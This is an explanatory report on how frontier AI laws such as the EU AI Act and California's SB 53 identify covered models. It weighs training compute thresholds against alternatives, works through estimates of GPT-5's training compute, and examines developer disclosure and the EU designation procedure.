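# Identifying regulated frontier AI models without relying on training compute figures

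## Why frontier AI laws need a trigger, and why the first ones counted training compute

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate these models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety documents and report critical incidents to the state, and New York has a similar law. These duties take money and staff time, and the great majority of AI models are very unlikely to cause harm on the scale that worries legislators. Each law therefore needs a test for which models or developers it covers.

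That test is the law's trigger, and the number at which the trigger takes effect is the threshold. A model-based trigger uses a property of the model, such as its training compute, training cost or test scores. An entity-based trigger uses a property of the developer, such as its revenue or spending. Some laws combine the two.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a state policy group, describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what can be measured. General-purpose models ought to attract scrutiny when they are dangerous, but nobody can reliably measure that danger in advance, so legislators use a proxy.

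How accurate the stand-in must be depends on how it is used. A trigger can be a filter that selects models for a closer look, or a final finding that a model is dangerous, which leads directly to restrictions. A crude trigger does less harm as a filter, because a harmless model that it catches faces an unnecessary review rather than unnecessary restrictions. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a filter in its ecological risk assessments. Staff first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carry out the full study only if it does.

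The EU's trigger falls somewhere in between. The Act presumes that a model above its computing threshold has "high-impact capabilities", and so belongs in the most heavily regulated tier, unless the provider proves otherwise.

### What training compute counts

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is a quantity, not a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) compares it to the distance a car has travelled. One Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its full rated speed. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or about a thousand running for a year.

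Most of this work has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long first run in which a language model learns to predict text. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A developer can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can transfer much of the stronger model's ability at far lower cost.

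President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold, requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump has since revoked the order. The EU AI Act followed in 2024 with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. California adopted 10^26 in September 2025, and New York uses the same threshold.

These laws differ in which operations they count. The EU total includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

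Any such line will put some models on the wrong side, because risk rises by degrees. Over-inclusion means covering a model that the law was not meant for. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that Aramco Metabrain AI, a Saudi model, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and that xAI's Grok-3 took about forty times as much. A presumption meant for the most advanced models covers both. Under-inclusion means missing a model that carries the risk in question. Pistillo and colleagues cite MegaSyn, a small specialised model for drug discovery. When researchers redirected it to look for toxic molecules, it listed tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. MegaSyn would fall far below any compute threshold set for large language models.

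### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler gave the fullest defence in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They start from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk, because people can misuse them for more things and more people come to rely on them. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these relationships is only approximate, and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

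The case for using training compute rests mostly on its practical advantages. A developer can calculate the figure cheaply from the design of the model and the amount of data, or from chip records. It can do so before training starts, because runs that use tens of thousands of chips are planned in advance, so a regulator can ask for precautions such as security against theft while the run is still going on. The companies that rent out computing power can check the total without seeing the model or its data. A developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold ends up with a less capable model, at least while methods stay the same. Students and small firms mostly fall below the threshold because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and for a 10^26 run about $70 million, assuming optimistic rental prices and excluding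 staff and experiments.

They also ranked compute against the alternatives, in what they present as a first pass. Four of their eleven metrics matter most here.

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | Before release, but not before development |
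| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | Sometimes before release, but not before development |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

The ratings are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements, but it is plausible that the metrics most closely tied to danger are harder to measure or become available later. Heim and Koessler concluded that compute should decide which models get a closer look, and that evaluations of those models should then decide what safeguards they need.

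Their advice that regulators count only pre-training compute has held up poorly. They gave it partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They expected later improvements to a model to be worth roughly a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, but thought these were unlikely to let it skip several generations. Within months, developers began releasing models whose strength came largely from work done after pre-training.

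### The case against

According to a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, pre-training once made up 90 to 99% of training compute, so the total described a model fairly well, but this is no longer true. Google is among the developers that compute thresholds cover.

The main cause is reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 50% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Its reasoning counterpart, o1, scored 77% and 95% at its high setting. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. The comparison is imperfect because o1 also uses more computation on each answer and OpenAI has not confirmed which model it started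 from. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better evidence because the scores come from one model at two stages. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

Counting reinforcement learning compute, as SB 53 does, only partly solves this problem. A plain sum gives every operation the same weight, but an operation spent on reasoning training has recently added much more capability than one spent on further pre-training. Two models with the same total can therefore differ greatly in capability.

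Compute counts can also leave out computation that goes into a model. When a developer distils a small "student" model from a large "teacher", the usual count includes the student's training but not the teacher's, though the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the compute. No current rule counts the computation used by reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The EU counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, which came to about a quarter of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, but Biden's order did not.

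Capability also grows after training. A model can produce many attempts and keep the best one, or reason for longer. It can also use tools, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 performed much better with them than without them, on the same training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, observe that a developer can, within limits, shift computation from training to use and get an equally capable model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, illustrates this with a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference with computation at the time of use. Ansari found no obligation tied to computation at the time of use in the EU Act, Biden's order or the UK's voluntary code. He still regards training compute as a useful first screen.

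Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made an economic argument against regulating models by training compute in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. US banking law regulates banks partly by the capital they hold, and although this distorts incentives, banks generally still want to grow. Compute, however, is a cost, so developers try to use less of it even without a law, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball's example was a Cohere model, released about a year after the original GPT-4, that outperformed it with roughly one eighteenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

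Ball argued that this creates a dilemma. If the authorities keep raising the threshold to follow the frontier, the law covers only a few large firms, while smaller firms soon reach the same capability with less compute and remain exempt. If they leave the threshold unchanged, more and more of the industry will cross it as chips get cheaper. Ball preferred to drop compute as a trigger for regulating models, except for some reporting duties, and to rely on existing law, technical standards and common practices for safety testing.

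### What the defenders answer

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) appeared the month after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that relied on compute and training cost. It argues that compute should be compared with the other available measures, not with perfect knowledge of risk, as critics do. User numbers, demonstrated impact and money spent all track a model's performance less well than training compute does, and many such measures are available only after release, when a dangerous model is already in use. Testing every new model directly would avoid the need for a proxy, but it would require thousands of expensive evaluations, most of them on models that obviously pose no such risk, and start-ups would suffer most.

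The point about timing is a strong argument against using user numbers or impact, but it has little force against using training cost, since a developer has a training budget before it has a model. The article also offered no data for ranking cost below compute. On Heim and Koessler's figures, the two rise together almost exactly at any given date. Over time, though, the same amount of compute costs less as chips get cheaper.

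The article suggested that laws could cover reasoning models by counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or even at the time of use, or by adding a clause for models that perform as well as those above the threshold. It called the last idea "a bit of a fudge". Such a clause would require measuring capability, which the compute count was supposed to make unnecessary, at least at the first stage.

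The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Epoch AI grants that developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, that auditors can check the figure afterwards, and that it is comparable across companies. It also expects the most capable models to keep coming from the largest compute budgets. A compute threshold is therefore still useful for identifying those models. It is much worse at catching distilled or heavily post-trained models that fall below it, and hardly anyone defends using it as a final finding that a model is dangerous.

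### How many models will cross the line

Researchers can quantify Ball's prediction that a fixed threshold would spread across the industry. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the total computation available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 30 to 40% of it to training models for release and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median for the cumulative number of models at each year's end, with the 90% interval in brackets.

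| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When the model was applied to 2020 to 2023, its intervals contained the true counts, but this is a weak check because Kumar and Manning had fitted it to data from those years. Epoch AI's later count is a better check. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 models probably above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out, which fits the forecast for the end of that year. For the higher threshold, Epoch AI projected around 30 models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

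These are counts of models, not of cases where the law applies. Some of these models will never reach the European or American market, and it is unclear whether the EU's rules for general-purpose models cover video generators. But companies that modify somebody else's model may also come under the rules. The database also favours prominent models, so the medians are more likely too low than too high.

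Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would keep the caseload from growing. But a developer would need to know the size of the largest run to apply the rule, and that run may belong to a competitor that has not published the figure.

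The EU's fixed threshold was still 10^25 in the legal text as of 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission can change it without new legislation. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite calls from experts and EU governments.

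### Three tests for any replacement

California's legislature expected its own definitions to need revision, and it wrote down what a good one would look like. Under section 22757.14(b) of the state's Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, officials who recommend changes must consider similar thresholds elsewhere, the views of interested parties, and three qualities of the definition itself:

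- **Advance notice.** Can a developer tell, before it begins to train or release a model, whether the law will cover it?
- **Simplicity.** How complicated is it to work out whether a person or a model is covered?
- **Outside verification.** Can somebody other than the developer check the answer?

The statute presents these three criteria as aims, not conditions. They apply equally well to triggers based on revenue, spending, test scores or a regulator's own decision, and the cases that follow are judged against them. They don't cover accuracy, so over-inclusion and under-inclusion have to be assessed separately. For example, a rule covering every AI company with an office in San Francisco would do well on all three criteria and still be a bad rule.

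Training compute does well on advance notice. It is a little less simple than it seems, because people disagree about which operations belong in the total. Outsiders could in theory verify it from a cloud provider's records, but in practice they don't have those records and must work from whatever the developer publishes. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list, only nine had compute estimates that Epoch AI rated as high-precision, and none of the nine came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

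## GPT-5: estimating a model whose developer publishes no training figures

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as its flagship model. It did not publish the model's training compute or the figures needed to calculate it. It is unclear from public evidence whether training GPT-5 took more or less than 10^26 FLOP, even though a model this prominent ought to be an easy case for a compute threshold.

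The fullest public analysis, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely took less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Previously, each whole-number generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Transformer reported that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone to continue that trend.

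The explanation is reasoning training, which Epoch AI estimates let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training gets the same result by spending only $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training as before.

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the computing power for experiments and enough good post-training data. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

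This argument rests on incentives and general trends, not a measurement, and the tenfold saving is a rough figure that varies with the benchmark. It supports the ranking of the two models better than any particular number. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page on the methods behind its model database, gives three error bands, each meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. An estimate can be off by a factor of 3 when the developer reports the details, by 10 when analysts must fill some gaps, and by 31 when they must mostly guess at plausible values. The original GPT-4 is in the widest band because the evidence is second-hand reporting about its hardware and training time, and the public evidence on GPT-5 seems no better.

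If estimates can be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction, the range around any central estimate between about 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP includes both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26. There is probably less doubt about whether GPT-5 reaches the EU threshold, since even Epoch AI's low estimate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 10^25.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

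The first method counts the arithmetic:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A language model processes text as word fragments called tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. If the developer trains on the same data twice, its tokens count twice.

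Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token. For these models, the formula should include only the active parameters. The base model of DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

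The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large training runs.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 60 days on 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an Nvidia H100. Sixty days is 5.18 million seconds, so at full speed the chips would perform 2.59 × 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation the total is about 1.04 × 10^26, and at 30% it is about 7.8 × 10^25. A rule with a 10^26 threshold would cover the model in the first case but not the second, despite the same hardware and training time. The model reaches the threshold at a utilisation of about 38.6%, but developers rarely publish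 their utilisation. The EU's lower threshold would cover the model in both cases.

The peak speed can be uncertain too. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI counts an operation the same in either format. OpenAI did not report how many H100-hours GPT-5's training took, but it did for gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model that it released for anyone to download in the same month. That model took 2.1 million H100-hours, which at 40% utilisation is 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 6 × 10^24 in 8-bit.

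Partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic, combining the low figures with 30% utilisation and the high figures with 50% gives a range of about 9 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP. This range is deliberately wide, since the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes. GPT-5 would fall below 10^26 FLOP across the whole range if it took a tenth as much compute as GPT-4.5, but could be on either side if it took half as much.

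### Which operations belong to GPT-5

Even with OpenAI's internal records, a regulator would have to decide which computation to count. Applying the first formula to pre-training data leaves out post-training. Reinforcement learning also needs a separate calculation, because much of it consists of generating answers, which takes about two operations per parameter per token instead of six.

In the example above, the run at 30% utilisation came to 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If post-training adds a fifth, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the total is 9.3 × 10^25, but if it adds a third, the total passes 10^26. Post-training compute was growing quickly when OpenAI built GPT-5, tenfold every four months by one estimate that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI did not expect that pace to last much more than a year, because post-training would soon make up a large part of total training compute.

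Synthetic data is harder to account for. If a larger model writes training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's count could exclude this work, include the computation used to write the text, or also include the computation used to train the larger model. Epoch AI raises the last possibility without settling it. The choice could reverse its ranking of GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 had written some of GPT-5's training data, and the count included GPT-4.5's own training, GPT-5's total would necessarily be higher than GPT-4.5's.

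Counting experimental runs could also reverse the ranking. Before the final run, a developer trains many experimental models to find out what works. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's finances, that the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and about $9 billion in 2025. Even on the highest assumptions, GPT-4.5's final run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the 2024 total. Epoch AI therefore thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments count, and less if they do not. SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications of the model, so it seems to exclude experiments.

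There is a reasonable case for leaving experiments out of the legal count, since one experiment may inform several later models and any way of dividing its compute among them would be arbitrary. But lessons from experiments are a large part of why a smaller final run is enough, so the count omits much of the effort behind a model like GPT-5.

### What developers disclose

Like other leading models, GPT-5 has no published training compute figure. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found no company-reported figure for any model on a timeline of the leading ones, and no outside estimate for almost all of those released in the past year. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but without published figures, outsiders cannot readily check Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5.

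Anthropic has disclosed a little more. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the company said most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and many used considerably less. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. The statement does not name the models within this limit or give a figure for any of them.

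A legal threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some models that, according to Anthropic, had advanced the frontier of capability. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer in California and New York if it had trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold.

The most systematic evidence on disclosure is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. OpenAI's was o3, since GPT-5 was not yet out. The average score fell to 40 from 58 the year before, though the researchers had replaced or changed most of the indicators and made some stricter. Nine indicators concern compute, including the amount used for the final training run, the total including experiments, the hardware, the training time and the energy used.

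| Compute indicators met, out of nine | Companies and models |
|---|---|
| 9 | IBM (Granite 3.3), Writer (Palmyra X5) |
| 4 | DeepSeek (R1) |
| 2 | AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6), Meta (Llama 4) |
| 1 | Alibaba (Qwen 3), Amazon (Nova Premier), Google (Gemini 2.5), xAI (Grok 3) |
| 0 | Anthropic (Claude 4), Midjourney (V7), Mistral (Medium 3), OpenAI (o3) |

Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in the final run. The companies with one point got it for naming whose computers they used. AI21 Labs published a compute total of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but none in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that the models thought to have used the most compute came from the most secretive developers, so developers disclose the least about the models most likely to exceed a compute threshold.

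A developer can make an estimate possible without publishing its total training compute. DeepSeek disclosed its hardware and training time, which are the main inputs to the second formula. Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta disclosed the size of their training data and let anyone download their models, so outsiders can use the first formula. OpenAI disclosed too little about o3 for either formula. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its report on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took up the matter.

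### What indirect evidence can prove

When a developer publishes nothing, a regulator can still estimate an upper limit on a training run from the number of chips in the developer's data centres and the time available. This can rule out a small company, since 1,000 H100s at 50% utilisation would need more than six years to reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold. It is much less informative about a large one. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s in late 2025. A million of them at 40% utilisation could reach 10^26 FLOP in about three days, so the company could exceed the threshold, but its chip count does not show which of its models did.

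Electricity use gives similar evidence. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power draw by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server hardware, and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, so 50,000 H100s rated at 700 watts each draw about 69 megawatts. A regulator that knows which chips a site uses can reverse the calculation to estimate their number from the size of the grid connection. Meter readings would also show when the site was busy, but a data centre draws power whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

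A model's price can help estimate its maximum size. A model with a trillion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^18 operations to read a million tokens. On Nvidia's GB200 chips, at $3.20 per chip-hour and 60% utilisation, that costs roughly $0.60. OpenAI's lowest price for GPT-5, for work that customers submit in batches, was about $0.62 per million input tokens. GPT-5 could therefore have up to about a trillion active parameters if OpenAI sold at cost, or half a trillion if half the price was profit. The price does not set a lower limit on size or reveal the number of training tokens, which matters just as much to total training compute. Speed is even weaker evidence, because a fast model may be small or its developer may be using more chips for each request.

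Analysts can also estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit a curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is known, then use it to estimate the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. Epoch AI used this method for several models on its 2025 list whose developers had disclosed too little for a direct estimate. It works best when the new model is about as efficient as those used to fit the curve.

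Inferring training compute from test scores works poorly for GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks but very likely used less compute. A curve fitted to older models would therefore overestimate its compute. The method is also circular for a regulator. Compute thresholds use compute as a proxy for capability, so a regulator that infers compute from capability might as well use the test scores directly.

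Together, these sources could justify asking a developer for its records, but they could not settle a case close to the threshold, where a 10% difference in the total can decide the outcome.

### Reasons for secrecy

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies treat compute as a competitive advantage because they have invested heavily in it. The companies' concern about disclosing it is credible, because a competitor that knows how much compute went into a model and can test the model can work out how efficient the developer's methods are. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, wants companies to publish the figure because it would show how much of AI's progress comes from more computing and how much from better methods, but competitors would learn this along with the public.

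Wan and colleagues reply that the large differences in disclosure between companies show that secrecy is a choice. IBM and Writer compete in the same industry and disclosed everything the index asked about compute. But neither company is racing to build the most capable model, so their disclosure is weaker evidence about companies that are. IBM put the whole cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million. A better reply is that a developer reveals little about how to build a model by publishing its total training compute. The same total could come from a large model trained on little data or a small one trained on a lot, and it does not show what the data was or how the post-training worked.

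The other reason is security. Anthropic and Google have cited it for withholding some of the information the index asks for, yet both describe their protections against model theft in enough detail to earn the index's point for doing so. It is hard to see how a compute total would help a thief more than a description of the defences. Details of a cluster's location and layout are more sensitive, but a compute threshold does not require anyone to publish them.

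Bachler adds that companies already have the figures and could publish them immediately. Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's article, objected that companies would count in different ways and that an operation on an old chip is not equivalent to one on a new chip. A standard counting rule would solve most of the problem of differences in counting.

Both reasons weigh against publishing the figures, but much less against giving them to a regulator in confidence, which the European Commission can require under the AI Act. To check a developer's total, a regulator would need the active parameters, training tokens, chip-hours and number format for both pre-training and post-training. It could then calculate utilisation, the share of the chips' maximum possible computation that was used for training. If utilisation is 80%, well above the usual range, the developer has probably overstated the computation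 or left out some of the chips. If it is 10%, the regulator should ask what else the chips were used for.

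## The EU AI Act: designation by capability and reach

The EU AI Act classifies a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" based on what it can do or how much it affects the European market. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, but the European Commission can also designate a model whose training took far less.

Article 51(1) sets out two ways to classify a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk. Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", as judged with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act's preamble, reprinted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Under point (b), the Commission can decide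 that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, after considering the criteria in Annex XIII. Within Article 51, compute appears only in paragraph 2, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

The capability test compares a model with the best models at the time, while the compute threshold is fixed, so the two increasingly cover different models. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 is still covered by the presumption, though it may since have fallen far behind the best models. A newer model may match the best ones with half the threshold's compute, and the presumption would not cover it.

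Article 51 also does not specify how close to the top a model must be. "The most advanced" models could mean the best two or the best twenty, and the European Commission text of 27 July 2026 contains no benchmark or score. The Commission can add both through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and national governments can block.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

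The provider normally starts the process by notifying the Commission. *Article 52* of the AI Act requires it to do so within two weeks of its model meeting the capability test, directly or through the compute presumption, or within two weeks of learning that the model will meet it. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate the compute total before the main pre-training run begins. A developer that commits its chips in January to a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP ending in June would therefore have to notify the Commission months before the model is finished.

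With the notification, the provider may try to rebut the classification by showing that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack sufficient support. The guidelines point providers towards evidence about capability, such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is still in training. Aramco Metabrain AI, which only just passes the threshold by Epoch AI's estimate, looks like a natural candidate for rebuttal if it scores well below the leading models. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime.

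If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that the provider has not notified, it may designate the model itself. It may also designate a model based on the Annex XIII criteria, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. A qualified alert is a reasoned warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The Commission is never required to designate a model, even after an alert.

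A provider can ask the Commission to reassess an Annex XIII designation after six months, if it has objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. It can also challenge the decision in the EU courts. Article 52 does not extend the right to reassessment to models classified through the compute presumption, so the 2024 model that has fallen behind has no express way to leave the category.

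Finally, the Commission must publish a list of the models in the category and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### Models that another company has modified

A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one, with a provider's duties. As the law firm Paul Weiss noted, the guidelines offer indicative criteria rather than an exhaustive method for deciding when this happens or which models carry systemic risk.

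Compute is also the main criterion for modifications. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model is in the systemic-risk category and the company can neither find out nor estimate that model's compute, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

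This rule has the same weakness as the compute threshold. Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek's R1-Zero far better at mathematics with only a fifth as much compute as pre-training. An outside company that did the same to a downloaded model would stay under one third, so it would not be a provider under this rule.

The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, commissioned six studies from outside experts, and European Commission (2025) presents them together. As an alternative, one of them proposes judging a modified model by how much its behaviour has changed. That would be more accurate, but the company would find the result harder to predict, since it would have to finish the modification before measuring the change.

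### The Annex XIII criteria

Annex XIII lists seven criteria for designation. Some are easy to check from outside once a model is on the market, but others depend on the provider's own records.

| Criterion | Can the AI Office check it without the provider? |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Exactly, if anyone can download the model. Otherwise, only roughly. |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens | Only in outline, from the summary of training content that providers must publish. |
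| (c) Training compute, or a combination of estimated cost, time and energy | Only within wide error bands, unless the provider has published the details. |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each | Largely, by using the model. |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including the range of tasks without extra training, ability to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Largely, by testing the model. |
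| (f) High impact on the EU market through reach, which the Act presumes at 10,000 registered business users established in the EU | No. The evidence is in customer records. |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | No, although surveys and web traffic give a rough idea. |

The AI Office can often get the missing figures by asking for them. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation that includes the number of parameters, information about the training data, and the computation and energy used. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk, but the AI Office can at least count the parameters of exempt models itself.

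User numbers are not part of the standard documentation, and they are hard to define. Many businesses use a model through a cloud company or inside another firm's software, and the annex does not specify whether these businesses count as registered users. A downloadable model may have no registered users even if many businesses run it.

The 10,000-user presumption also has a weaker effect than the compute presumption. It establishes only that a model has a high impact on the market, which is one of seven criteria, and does not by itself put the model in the category. The annex does not weight the criteria or set a minimum number that a model must meet. The Commission can change the criteria, including the figure of 10,000, by delegated act.

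### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The model scores as well as the leading models on the main public tests, and 12,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it. The model could enter the category in three ways.

| Route | Who starts the process | What needs proof | What the provider can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption | The provider, by notifying | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | The total is lower, or the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk |
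| Capability test, without the presumption | The provider, by notifying, or the Commission if it does not | Capabilities that match the most advanced models | The scores overstate what the model can do, or it exceptionally presents no systemic risk |
| Annex XIII designation | The Commission, alone or after a qualified alert | Equivalent capabilities or impact | The scores or user count are wrong, or, after six months, circumstances have changed |

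The AI Office would want to know whether the compute figure is complete, because the EU total includes synthetic data and fine-tuning. If the 6 × 10^24 FLOP covers only pre-training, adding a quarter for synthetic data, as with Microsoft's phi-4, and a fifth for reinforcement learning, as with R1-Zero, gives 8.7 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold. But if the company instead used 5 × 10^24 FLOP running a larger model to write training data, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. An outside estimate could not settle whether the model crosses the threshold, because even in Epoch AI's narrowest error band, a factor of 3, an estimate of 6 × 10^24 means anything from 2 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25.

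If the total stays below 10^25, the company may still have a duty to notify, since leading scores suggest that the model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission has no presumption in this case and must prove those capabilities from evidence. It can gather much of this evidence itself by paying for ordinary customer access. The company might reply that its training data resembled the test questions, or that the leading models do much better on long tasks that the tests leave out.

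The scores would count strongly in favour of designation under Annex XIII, and the user count would create a presumption of market impact. Compute at 60% of the threshold would count against designation, but not heavily. The company's best argument on reach may be that some of the 12,000 accounts are duplicates or belong to firms established outside the EU. If 2,001 of them are, the count falls to 9,999, below the 10,000 required, and the presumption no longer applies. The Commission could still consider whatever reach it can prove.

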